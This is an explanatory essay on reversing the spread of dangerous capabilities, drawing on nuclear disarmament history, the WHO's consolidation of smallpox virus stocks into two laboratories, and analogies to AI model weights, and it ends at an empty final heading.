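# Can the Spread of Dangerous Capabilities Be Reversed? Smallpox, Nuclear Disarmament and Artificial Intelligence

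## What it means to reverse the spread of a dangerous capability

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more holders, which may be states, laboratories, companies or individuals. The capability may be a nuclear weapon, a stock of smallpox virus, or an artificial intelligence (AI) model that could help its user do serious harm. Reversal is a lasting fall in the number of holders, or in how much they hold, after the capability has spread.

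Nuclear weapons provide the fullest record of states giving up a dangerous capability or stopping before they acquired it. Nine states together had about 12,187 nuclear weapons at the start of 2026, according to *World nuclear forces*, a count by the Stockholm peace-research institute SIPRI. Four others (South Africa, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine) once had nuclear weapons and gave them up. Many more started programmes but stopped before building a bomb. The publisher's description of *Delaying Doomsday*, a book on nuclear reversal, says that roughly three times as many countries gave up a nuclear programme or finished weapons as kept arsenals. With nine nuclear states today, that would be about twenty-seven countries. Since only four of them had finished weapons, most of these reversals ended programmes that had not yet produced a bomb. A count of reversals is therefore hard to interpret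 without knowing what each country gave up.

### The layers of a capability

Making a nuclear weapon is a long process, and a state can lose one part of that process while keeping the rest. It therefore helps to separate five layers of a capability: the finished weapons (or, for a disease, the samples), the material they need, the plants and machines that produce them, the knowledge of how to make them, and the desire to have them.

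*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) divides the problem a little differently, into materials, competencies, meanings and institutions. "Materials" include weapons, their ingredients and the factories. "Meanings" are the beliefs that make a weapon seem worth having. Ritchie added institutions to an older scheme because a weapons complex lasts only if someone funds it, modernises its sites and trains recruits. A simpler distinction applies across all four categories, between capacity (what a state could rebuild with) and intent (whether it would want to).

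Uranium shows why the material should be treated as a separate layer. Only 0.72 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Enrichment raises that share, often by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent is called low-enriched uranium and is the usual fuel of power stations, while uranium at 20 percent or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU). Any HEU can be used in a weapon, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons*, but weapon makers usually want 90 percent or more because they then need less of it.

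The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which one can no longer rule out a nuclear explosive. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* lists the values as 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU). About three and a half tonnes of natural uranium contain 25 kg of uranium-235, and an enrichment plant needs more than that because it never extracts all of it. So a state that loses its HEU but keeps its centrifuges can replace the material with time and money, while a state that also loses its centrifuges has to rebuild its enrichment industry first.

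Japan is an example of a reversal that reached only one layer. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, Japan removed 45 kg of HEU from the Kyoto University Critical Assembly, a research reactor, and sent it to the United States. If the fuel was 90 percent enriched, it held about 40 kg of uranium-235, more than one and a half significant quantities. The transfer left the world with one fewer site holding material fit for a weapon, but Japan has never had a bomb to give up, and it kept its nuclear engineers, power reactors and enrichment plant.

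Reversals also differ in how deep they go. Ritchie uses a scale that Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo proposed in 2011, which ranks disarmament by how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. At the shallow end, a state takes apart every nuclear explosive but keeps everything else, including the warhead components. At the deep end, it abandons the weapons and all means of producing them. Ritchie would extend the scale further, to limits on civilian nuclear power, because a country with reactors and fuel plants has a head start on one without. No point on the scale guarantees that a state will stay disarmed, since one willing to spend as much money and time as it takes can probably rearm. The word "lasting" in the definition of reversal therefore has to mean "expensive and slow to undo".

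A shallow reversal leaves a state with latency, the ability to build a weapon soon without having one. States with more latency are more likely to seek and acquire weapons. But Mattiacci and Jones, whose abstract the Rising Powers Initiative has posted, found in a statistical model of nuclear programmes that latency also makes states more likely to reverse course, because it makes it easier to start again later. If they are right, the reversals that governments accept most readily may be the ones that leave the most latency in place.

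### Kinds of reversal

Consolidation means that many holders destroy their stocks or send them to a few approved sites. Smallpox is the standard example. As the disease disappeared, laboratories in many countries gave up their samples of the virus, until two official collections remained. After consolidation, the capability still exists, but fewer parties hold it.

Dismantlement means taking apart finished weapons and the plants that made them. When the maker does this, it starts with all its knowledge of the weapons intact, because the people who built them also take them apart. *A theory of nuclear disarmament*, an article on why states give up their arsenals, notes that South Africa is still the only state to have built a nuclear arsenal and then dismantled it.

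Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up and returned them to Russia in the mid-1990s, according to NTI's *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection*. Such a handover immediately reduces the number of holders, whatever the recipient later does with the warheads. Scholars still disagree about how much control the three new states had over the warheads on their territory, and therefore about whether they were fully holders.

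Renunciation is a holder's declared decision to give up a weapon or a programme to build one. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* uses the word more narrowly, to mean giving up an entire arsenal, including warheads and delivery systems. If a programme is unfinished, there is no weapon to surrender, so reversal has to deal with the equipment, material and plans. Libya gave up such a programme. According to NTI, Brazil and Argentina abandoned theirs before they accepted any binding restraint.

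Capabilities can also decay without anyone deciding that they should. Part of the skill of making weapons is tacit knowledge, learned through practice and from other people, and it is lost when the people who have it retire. Ritchie describes how the American weapons complex began to lose expertise this way in the 1990s, while the country still had thousands of warheads, until the government intervened to stop the decline. This is the opposite of the Japanese case, because the knowledge declined while the material remained. Ritchie borrows the terms "weak decline" and "strong decline" for the possible outcomes. In weak decline, nobody makes or uses the technology any more, but its other elements survive and reviving it can be straightforward. In strong decline, the materials and the people with the expertise are also gone, so reviving it is very hard.

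Past cases of nuclear disarmament show that reversal is possible, but most were among the easier cases. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* defines a "hard case" as the complete disarmament of a state that also has an active weapons complex, with people whose jobs and budgets depend on it, and a public culture that favours keeping the bomb. South Africa fits this definition only partly. Its government did not disclose the weapons until it had dismantled them, so the public had formed no attachment to them. None of the long-established nuclear powers, where reversal would be hardest, has disarmed.

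### The treaty and the agencies

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and has had no end date since 1995. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' overview, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, reports that 191 states have joined. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* counts 190, or 191 with North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

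The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two classes. The text published by UNODA defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise not to receive or make such weapons. The cut-off date matters for reversal because a state that built its first bomb after that date must give up its nuclear weapons to join.

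Article X also lets a state withdraw from the NPT on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported in November that Iran's parliament was considering withdrawal. Diao and Shadati (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that the country's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, had just called for a review of membership. A promise under the NPT therefore binds a state only while it remains a member.

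The IAEA checks that members keep their promises through inspections and accounting, known as safeguards. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites. Safeguards depend on the material layer, because inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a container but have no comparable way to measure what an engineer knows.

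For smallpox, the corresponding body is the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for public health, founded in 1948. It led the campaign against the disease and declared it eradicated in 1980. The WHO works largely through recommendations. Its member states vote on resolutions at a yearly assembly, and it has no general right to search their laboratories for undeclared virus.

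### Restraint and defence

Reversal differs from restraint, in which a state or company never acquires the capability. In the 1960s, forecasters expected dozens of nuclear-armed states. Those states did not appear, and Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, gives much of the credit to the United States for creating a political climate that discouraged them. Some of the countries had started programmes and dropped them, while others never started. Levite also describes nuclear hedging, a strategy between pursuing the bomb and rolling a programme back. A hedging state has no bomb to give up but keeps the option of building one.

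Measures that help prevent a capability from spreading may make its spread harder to reverse. Mattiacci and Jones found that the non-proliferation regime, meaning the NPT and the institutions around it, discourages states from starting a nuclear programme but made states that already had one less likely to give it up. The many countries that never built a bomb are therefore poor evidence that countries with one can be persuaded to give it up. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, expects a similar difficulty with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. Once they have spread, Trager argues, destroying existing capabilities and stopping people from using what they know may be much harder than preventing the spread would have been.

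Defence makes a capability less harmful without taking it away from its holders. If a hidden vial of smallpox were released, it would harm fewer people in a population with immunity. When a software company repairs a flaw, the people who knew how to exploit it no longer can, and the company doesn't need to learn who they were. This is defence's great advantage over reversal, which depends on finding the holders or on their coming forward. But defence has to keep working for as long as the capability exists, and nobody has built a defence against nuclear weapons that a large attack could not overwhelm.

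### The same layers in artificial intelligence

An AI model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that its developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. They are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer's help. If the model is open-weight, anyone may download the file. The hardware consists mainly of AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips in large data centres, but running a finished copy takes far fewer. Only a handful of companies can manufacture the most advanced chips.

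The five layers carry over, with some strain:

| Layer | Nuclear weapons | Smallpox | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weapons or samples | Warheads | Vials of live virus | Weights of a trained model |
| Material | HEU or plutonium | The same vials, since the virus can multiply | Training data |
| Plants and machines | Enrichment plants, reactors, workshops | Laboratories able to grow the virus | Data centres and their chips |
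| Knowledge | Weapon design and the craft of manufacture | Methods of growing and handling the virus | Training methods and engineering skill |
| Wish | Security, status | Research, or use as a weapon | Profit, research, military advantage |

The strain is greatest in the top row. Duplicating a warhead takes more uranium or plutonium, while copying a weights file costs almost nothing. Trager draws the same contrast within autonomous weapons, where the software is easy to copy but hardware on the scale of a swarm may take the resources of a large actor. Trager still sees opportunities to restrict both, provided that violations can be punished. The remaining questions are which layers states and laboratories have given up, what made them willing and able to do so, and whether any of those conditions hold for a capability whose finished form is a file.

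## The argument that proliferation cannot be undone

Many writers on weapons and technology doubt that anyone can reverse the spread of a dangerous capability. Their reasons differ, but together they form an argument with four premises:

1. Nobody will ever find all the copies or stocks.
2. Some holders will refuse to give theirs up.
3. The knowledge of how to make the thing stays, even after the thing itself has gone.
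4. Making it again gets cheaper as technology improves.

These premises seem to imply that a capability that has spread can never be permanently confined to a few hands again. People often also conclude that early spread closes off an option that waiting would have kept open, because a government or company can loosen its control later but cannot regain it.

### How strong the premises are

In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of advanced encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages secret. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* attributes the failure largely to how easily algorithms and computer code travel, and to the growth of trade over the internet. Nobody could have listed the copies, let alone collected them. Physical stocks are easier to count, but an inspector who confirms every item on a holder's list has checked only that the list is correct. It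 is much harder to establish that the list is complete, because that takes evidence that no unlisted items exist.

The more holders a dangerous capability has, the more likely it is that one will refuse to give it up, because, as Sandberg observes, large groups of people always contain some outliers. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* gives a further reason for states to refuse, the endowment effect, which is people's tendency to mind losing something more than they would value gaining it. A government that would never have started a bomb programme may therefore still keep a bomb it already has. None of today's nine nuclear-armed states looks ready to disarm. The Washington Times (2026) reported in June, citing a SIPRI study, that all nine are modernising their arsenals.

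The premise about knowledge is often put as the claim that nuclear weapons cannot be "disinvented". Barry Buzan, a scholar of international relations, wrote this in 1987 and called disarmament a "non-starter". Within a few years, as *A theory of nuclear disarmament* points out, South Africa and three former Soviet republics had given up nuclear arsenals. Buzan was right that the weapons could not be disinvented, since the physics stayed in the textbooks, but he was wrong to rule out disarmament. Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, makes a narrower claim in New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*, which is that no disarmament is strictly irreversible because people who could build nuclear weapons from scratch once can do it again. That is true, but it is an objection only to reversals that have to be permanent.

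Knowledge can also outlast the purpose it was shared for. *Spreading Temptation*, a statistical study of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, found that even training a country's nuclear scientists makes the country more likely to seek a bomb later and to get one. Some of that link may run the other way, since a government already interested in the bomb has good reason to ask for training.

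The broadest support for the premise about falling costs is a conjecture by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Sandberg discusses at length. Bostrom conjectures that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg adds that achieving a given technological end has generally become easier over time. Nuclear weapons are a lucky exception, because they need rare substances that a state must refine at great expense in special facilities. But the conjecture is about whether anyone will ever obtain a capability, not how many hold it at a given time. It would still be true if a capability stayed in two laboratories forever and never spread.

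Sandberg's own survey of bans found that they tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one body decides and enforces. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives to have it are strong, or when many parties are involved. None of the bans worked perfectly, but some still had a large effect. A US law of 2006 stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling websites. Gamblers could get round it, but an online gambling market aimed at Americans did not grow. How much the gaps in a ban matter depends on what the few who still have the technology can do with it.

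### Two calculations

Suppose that 75 holders have a capability, about the number of laboratories known to have smallpox virus in the 1970s. Each of them gives it up with probability 0.99, independently of the rest. The probability that all 75 do so is

0.99^75 ≈ 0.47, or 47%.

So although each holder is almost certain to comply, complete success is slightly less likely than not. With 10,000 holders the result is far worse, even if each is ten times less likely to refuse:

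0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045, or about 0.005%.

If 10,000 holders each comply independently with a probability of 0.999, the chance that all of them comply is about one in 22,000. On average, ten would keep what they have. For an even chance that all comply, each would have to comply with a probability of about 0.99993.

Now suppose instead that each holder has a 0.1% chance every year of causing a disaster, again independently. With *n* holders, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is 7.2% for 75 holders and 0.2% for two. Going from 75 holders to two therefore removes about 97% of the yearly risk. If three others secretly kept their stocks, the risk with five holders would be 0.5%, still a small fraction of the original. The difference grows over time if the reversal lasts. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one disaster is about 98% with 75 holders and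 about 10% with two.

The compliance calculation applies when a single remaining copy restores most of the danger. This happens if the last holder can copy the capability and spread it again, or if being the only holder would give a state power over everyone who had disarmed. The calculation also applies when holders will disarm only if all the others do. The yearly-risk calculation suits dangers that arise separately at each site, such as a laboratory accident, a theft or a false alarm, as long as the number of holders does not grow again. Smallpox virus poses both kinds of danger. Closing most of the laboratories that hold it makes an accidental escape much less likely, but does little about a government that has hidden some of the virus as a weapon.

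The yearly-risk calculation also assumes that all holders are equally dangerous. This makes reversal look more effective, because the careful holders are probably the first to cooperate. Suppose one reckless holder has a 5% yearly chance of causing a disaster and the other 74 have a 0.03% chance each. Their combined yearly risk is about 7.1%. If a campaign persuades all 74 to give up the capability but fails to persuade the reckless one, the yearly risk only falls to 5%.

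Both calculations assume that holders decide independently, and this is their weakest assumption. Holders respond to the same treaties, great powers and political upheavals. *The Little-Known Story of Nuclear Reversal*, a study by Müller and Schmidt published in Russian, counts 26 states that gave up nuclear weapons work between 1945 and 2005, 14 of them in the ten years from 1986 to 1995. One state's decision can also prompt another's. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, examined unilateral steps such as the US renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 and argues that they can restart stalled negotiations and begin to rebuild trust.

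Shared influences can make complete success much more likely. Suppose the political climate has a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being bad. Each of the 75 holders complies with probability 0.9999 in a good climate and 0.901 in a bad one. The average compliance rate is still 99%, but the probability that all 75 comply is about 89%, compared with 47% if they decided independently. However, failures are concentrated in the bad climate, where about seven holders refuse on average.

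Reversal can also be harder because each state's choice depends on what others do. A state that suspects its neighbours of hiding stocks has a reason to hide its own. A weapon also becomes more valuable to its holders as fewer others have it, so the last few may be much harder to persuade to give it up than the first few were.

### Loosening control and regaining it

The claim that early spread closes off an option concerns the value of waiting, which also depends on how much a later reversal would achieve. In an invented example, spreading a capability brings a benefit of 10 if it is harmless and a loss of 50 if it is harmful, and the chance that it is harmful is 10%. Spreading it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Waiting a year to find out reduces the benefit from 10 to 9 but avoids the loss, so its expected value is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Waiting is much better, even though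 spreading the capability now would also do more good than harm on average.

With these numbers, spreading the capability at once becomes the better choice if holders could later give it up and doing so would remove more than 82% of the harm. By the yearly-risk calculation, a reversal from 75 holders to two would remove 97%, well above that threshold. The same reversal falls short by the compliance calculation, because it has only a 47% chance of eliminating every copy and anything less is assumed to achieve nothing. The argument for holding back is therefore strongest where one leftover copy is nearly as bad as many.

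The example may be wrong to assume that a year's delay would reveal whether the capability was harmful. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes the Collingridge dilemma, which the historian of science David Collingridge identified in 1980. While a technology is new, a society can still control it but does not know enough about its harms to choose the right controls. By the time the harms are clear, people and firms depend on the technology and resist any limit on it. If harms appear mainly through use, as Collingridge thought, the owner of a capability kept in one laboratory may learn very little about its harms by waiting a year.

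Collingridge's reason why late control fails also differs from the one in the four premises. In his account, it is enough that the holders have profits, jobs or votes at stake, even if no copy is hidden and everyone knows where the stocks are. Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters described a related problem in fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how large a catch is sustainable and governments are under political pressure to accept the optimistic estimate. Such pressure can ease when an industry declines or a government changes, but a change of government does not make a lost vial any easier to find.

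*Social Control of Technological Risks* rejects the extreme form of the dilemma, in which adequate control is impossible. Rich countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and later cut their emissions. They have also kept civil aviation and nuclear power mostly safe, partly because technically competent organisations run a fairly small number of sites or use highly standardised designs. Capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined have been harder to control.

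According to the article, letting control lag behind and then catch up works only if nature does not suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage first. The car example also depends on the fact that cars wear out, which the article does not discuss. A rule for new cars eventually covers nearly the whole fleet, whereas a copied file lasts as long as anyone keeps it.

### How many states have turned back

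Forecasters who reasoned from the four premises were wrong about nuclear weapons more than once. Early predictions of dozens of nuclear-armed states failed. According to *Ideas, Beliefs, and Nuclear Policies* (Long and Grillot, 2000), some analysts attributed this to the discipline that the superpowers had imposed during the Cold War, and predicted rapid proliferation once the Cold War ended. Instead, several countries gave up their weapons or programmes.

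The number of states that have reversed course depends on what counts as starting. Levite, whose *Never Say Never Again* set the terms of the debate in 2002, defined reversal broadly. His definition covers any state that began activities aimed at acquiring nuclear weapons and later turned back, even if it kept its ambitions, and even if there is no proof that its government ever ordered a bomb. Using this definition, Müller and Schmidt found 37 states that had engaged in nuclear weapons activity since 1945. Their table shows that 26 had stopped by 2005. The eleven still active were the nine present nuclear powers, Iran and Syria.

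Those 26 reversals are nearly three times the number of nuclear arsenals today, close to the ratio given in the description of *Delaying Doomsday*, a 2020 book by the political scientist Rupal Mehta. But only four of the 26 states possessed finished weapons. The other 22 stopped earlier, some after doing little more than studying the idea.

*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) gives a narrower count and sorts states by how far they went. Some 31 countries at least explored a weapons programme, 17 launched one, and ten acquired deliverable weapons. The James Martin Center's notice of the same paper gives 16 launched programmes, not 17. The table shows how the choice of count changes the share of states that stopped before they had a weapon. It leaves out the three states that inherited Soviet warheads. The shares based on Bleek's counts are upper limits, because a state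 without a weapon may still be trying to get one.

| Count | What counts as a start | States that started | Stopped before having a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Schmidt | Any nuclear weapons activity | 34 | 22 (65%) |
| Bleek | Exploring a programme | 31 | At most 21 (68%) |
| Bleek | Launching a programme | 17 | At most 7 (41%) |

States have given up finished nuclear weapons much less often than they have dropped weapons programmes, whether or not inherited arsenals are counted. Ten states built their own nuclear weapons, and only South Africa has given them up. Adding the three states that inherited theirs makes four out of thirteen. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) leaves those three out on the grounds that they never had operational control of the warheads. Schiff (2025), in *Nonproliferation and the Budapest Memorandum*, a letter to *Physics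 Today*, insists that they were nuclear-armed states that gave up their arsenals.

### Why the counts disagree

Governments keep nuclear weapons work secret, and political leaders do not always make the decision to begin it. Müller and Schmidt note that military officers or nuclear scientists may start the work, and that leaders may allow it without directing it. They also note that some states, including Argentina and Sweden, wanted the ability to make a bomb more than the bomb itself. Ambiguity can also help a leader, who can tell opponents of the bomb that nothing has been decided and supporters that the option remains open.

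Sweden's case shows that even the date of a reversal can be uncertain. The government declared that it would not develop nuclear weapons and officially ended its design studies in the mid-1960s. But its defence research institute continued very similar work, on the grounds that Sweden had to understand the weapons an enemy might use against it. That work ended only after Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968.

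A dataset can also record a reversal that never took place. An earlier study by Jo and Gartzke dated the end of Libya's nuclear activity to the late 1980s, but Libya bought equipment and design documents during the 1990s and renounced its programme only in 2003. Müller and Schmidt added 14 entries that the study had omitted, including second programmes by Germany and Japan after the Second World War. They also added 11 states to the list in another study, by Singh and Way.

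They argue that the omissions were not random. The missing cases included countries that explored the bomb while in a defensive alliance, and countries that stopped after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. Leaving out the allied countries makes alliances look better at preventing proliferation than they are, and leaving out the countries that stopped after the treaty makes it look less useful.

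By contrast, Müller and Schmidt's own list can be criticized for including too many states. It counts Canada because it took part in the wartime Manhattan Project, and Chile on circumstantial evidence that they acknowledge no good study has confirmed. Such states had little to give up when they turned back. If the threshold for counting a state as having started toward a bomb is low enough, reversal will look common and easy. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, still includes states that only "seriously toyed" with the idea of a bomb.

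Selection affects the counts in another way. The states that found it easiest to stop have mostly stopped, and the nine that remain are the ones for which stopping is hardest, so 26 out of 37 does not mean that the next state has a 70% chance of disarming. Secrecy adds an error of unknown size, since historians cannot count programmes that are still hidden or that began and ended without leaving a trace.

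### What makes reversal more likely

Statistical studies try to go beyond counting reversals by identifying the conditions that precede them. Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday* follows over time every state that engaged in nuclear weapons activity and compares the rewards and punishments that outsiders, chiefly the United States, offered or threatened. It finds that states are more likely to stop when outsiders use both and military force remains possible. A change of leader affects how well such offers work. Mehta acknowledges that there are few cases to learn from.

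In a review of *Delaying Doomsday*, Vivek Thangam objects that the analysis records sanctions only as present or absent, so freezing one official's bank account counts the same as shutting an industry out of world trade. Thangam also asks whether the threat of attack, which helps to end some programmes, also started others.

Whether a nuclear reversal seems to have lasted can depend heavily on when a researcher stops observing, as Iran shows. *Delaying Doomsday* presents Iran's 2015 agreement with the major powers as a decision to renounce its nuclear ambitions. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 and went to war with Iran the following February, as the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026) recounts. It would now be hard to call Iran's reversal lasting, though it looked complete in 2020.

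Müller and Schmidt emphasise domestic conditions and international norms. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, combined with democracy or a move towards it, is enough to make a state abstain or turn back, unless its programme was already deeply entrenched in its bureaucracy and politics when the treaty took effect in 1970. The timing gives some support to their claim about democracy. Only four states stopped between 1971 and 1985, when the treaty was already in force. The large wave came later and included several countries that were leaving authoritarian rule, such as South Korea, Taiwan and Chile. But the Cold War was ending in the same years, so it is difficult to separate its effect from that of democratisation.

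Mattiacci and Jones (2016), in *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, used a multistate model. Such a model places each country in a category, such as having no programme, pursuing a bomb or possessing one, and estimates what makes each move between categories more likely, including moves back. Separating the moves matters because the same factor can encourage countries both to start and to stop, and a count of nuclear states would miss both effects if they cancelled out.

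The finding that the non-proliferation regime makes states with programmes less likely to turn back seems to contradict Müller and Schmidt. Selection could produce this pattern even if the regime never made any government more stubborn. Suppose ten half-hearted states and ten determined ones all start programmes, and eight of the half-hearted states and two of the determined ones eventually turn back. Half of the programmes then end in reversal. If the regime instead deters the half-hearted states from starting, only a fifth of the remaining programmes do.

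Mattiacci and Jones's finding that latency encourages reversal as well as pursuit bears most directly on the argument that proliferation cannot be undone. In that argument, lasting knowledge and holders' reluctance to disarm are two separate obstacles. If they are right, lasting knowledge makes some holders more willing to disarm.

*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that a state without a bomb can still gain leverage from being able to make one. It can do so by threatening to build a bomb, being able to retaliate with one after a delay, or leaving rivals in doubt about what it already has. A government that ends its weapons program but keeps the ability to build a bomb therefore gives up less than it appears to.

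## How smallpox virus was gathered into two laboratories

Most of the laboratories that held smallpox virus in the 1970s kept a few frozen vials as known samples for comparison, in case a patient with a suspicious rash came to a local hospital. Their staff had never thought of the virus as a weapon. Asking them to give it up was a much smaller request than asking a government to give up nuclear weapons, so smallpox is a favourable test of the idea that proliferation can be reversed.

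The fullest account is *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox* (Fenner et al., 1988), a chapter of the WHO's official history of the eradication campaign. Fenner and his colleagues took part in the events they describe. Frank Fenner, a virologist, chaired the commission that certified eradication in 1979, and then the committee that recommended destroying the last of the virus. Even so, the chapter reports what the search missed as well as what it found.

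### From 75 laboratories to two

The WHO's smallpox unit began in 1975 by asking who had variola, the virus that causes smallpox. It wrote to the authorities of 181 countries and to the directors of the 823 laboratories on the WHO's world list of virus laboratories. To find holders who had not come forward, its staff also searched *Index Medicus*, a bibliography of medical papers, for work on variola from the previous few decades, and wrote to the laboratories that had published it. A director who had published on the virus could hardly deny ever having had it. But the search would have missed a hospital laboratory that kept a reference sample and never published anything.

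All but five of the 181 countries replied. Four of those five were small and known never to have had a laboratory that handled the virus. The fifth, China, had one stock, in Beijing, which brought the count to 75 laboratories.

In May 1976 the WHO's yearly World Health Assembly urged laboratories to destroy their smallpox virus if they did not need it. The WHO then asked holders outside its own network of smallpox centres to destroy their stocks or send them to one of two reference centres, in Atlanta and Moscow. Fifty-seven laboratories had done one or the other by July 1977.

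The number of holders fell from 75 to 18 in about two years, then took more than six years to fall to two. The table combines the yearly counts with dates from *Post-Eradication Operations*, another chapter of the same history.

| Date | Laboratories known to hold the virus | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 75 | The WHO writes to governments and laboratories |
| July 1977 | 18 | 57 laboratories have destroyed or transferred their stocks |
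| End of 1978 | 13 | Fatal laboratory infection in Birmingham, England, in August |
| End of 1979 | 7 | Five of the eight remaining European holders give up their stocks |
| End of 1980 | 6 | The US Army sends its stock to Atlanta |
| End of 1981 | 4 | The Dutch public health institute sends its stock to Atlanta |
| End of 1982 | 3 | Britain sends its last stock to Atlanta |
| End of 1983 | 2 | South Africa destroys its stock |

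Other counts differ slightly. *Smallpox stocks do not belong to the United States or Russia* (Hammond, 2011), which draws on WHO papers from the 1970s, gives 76 holders, ten of which still had the virus in November 1978. Fenner and colleagues count 13 at the end of that year. So even the number of declared holders is uncertain by two or three.

The countries that had suffered most recently from smallpox gave up the virus fastest. All 13 holders in the WHO's South-East Asia region, which includes India and Bangladesh, had done so by July 1977. Of the 17 holders that remained outside China, 15 were in Europe and the Americas, where many laboratories had the virus but the disease had mostly gone. Countries with recent epidemics had more reason to fear an escape, and they later argued hardest for destroying the virus.

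### Why the laboratories gave it up

The timing of the reductions suggests which motives mattered. The first 57 laboratories acted before the last natural case, in Somalia in October 1977, and a year or more before the Birmingham infection. They did so mainly because eradication was close and somebody had asked them to. According to Fenner and colleagues, directors in countries long free of smallpox had not thought of destroying their samples. With vaccinated staff and good technique, they considered variola safer to handle than some of the other microbes in their freezers.

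That view became harder to hold as laboratory accidents accumulated. In 1973 a worker at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine caught smallpox and survived, but two visitors to the hospital where she first stayed caught it and died. Two years later, Hammond recounts, an infected chimpanzee reportedly escaped from a laboratory in Munich and spent several days in the trees of a nearby park. Then, in August 1978, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham caught the disease and died. Her mother also fell ill, but recovered. Henry Bedson, the professor who ran the laboratory, killed himself. Fenner and colleagues attribute a dramatic change of attitude among European laboratory directors to his death and the press coverage. Consistent with this, five of the eight European laboratories that still held the virus at the end of 1978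 had disposed of it a year later.

Keeping the virus also became harder. In 1954 two researchers could store a patient's scabs in an envelope in a laboratory cupboard and test one each year to see whether the virus was still alive. The WHO's first guidance, in 1969, included little more than a separate room and yearly vaccination. By 1977 the WHO wanted controlled entry, filtered air, sealed cabinets and equipment to sterilise everything that left the room. The centres in Atlanta and Moscow each needed more than three years to build and test new laboratories, and did no research on live variola in the meantime. A hospital with a few reference vials had no reason to build such a laboratory.

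The WHO also kept asking laboratories to give up the virus, and its requests became broader each time. The 1976 resolution addressed laboratories that did not need the virus. By 1978 the assembly was asking every laboratory outside the WHO's network to give it up, and in 1980 it accepted a limit of four approved sites. Member states raised the matter every year. From 1978 the WHO also sent inspectors to the laboratories that still had stocks, so the few that kept the virus had to justify doing so repeatedly.

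Holders that did not want to destroy their virus could send it to an approved centre instead. Atlanta took in collections from Japan, the Netherlands, Britain, the US Army and a private American archive of microbes. The WHO's plan also said that outside scientists with approved experiments should be able to use the approved centres' facilities, so a laboratory could give up its virus without losing all access. This probably made agreement easier, though nobody can say how often, because the WHO records that Hammond consulted do not distinguish countries that destroyed their virus from those that transferred it.

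The two centres also took over testing suspicious samples from anywhere in the world, the job for which most laboratories had kept the virus. Fenner and colleagues report that the WHO's headquarters received 131 rumours of smallpox between 1980 and 1986, and that every one turned out to be something else, most often chickenpox.

South Africa did not trust this service to be available when needed. The country was politically isolated because of apartheid, and its health authorities feared that they could not diagnose an unexpected case without their own virus. The National Institute for Virology near Johannesburg therefore kept its samples in a high-security laboratory, although it had not used them for years.

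The British virologist Keith Dumbell got round the problem by using fragments of variola DNA, which he had cut and copied inside ordinary bacteria at Porton Down, a government research centre in England. The fragments cannot multiply or infect anyone, but a laboratory can compare a patient's sample with them. Once Dumbell had supplied a set, the South African government agreed to destroy the virus. On 9 December 1983, with Dumbell watching, the health minister destroyed 177 vials by heating them under pressure. A South African newsletter reported at the time that Atlanta still had a complete set of the same isolates.

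South Africa had a specific, practical reason for keeping the virus, and Dumbell's fragments addressed it in a way that another resolution from the assembly would not have. The fragments were enough because South Africa needed the virus for only one purpose, which was harmless. They would have been no use to a government that wanted smallpox as a weapon.

### Forgotten vials and secret stocks

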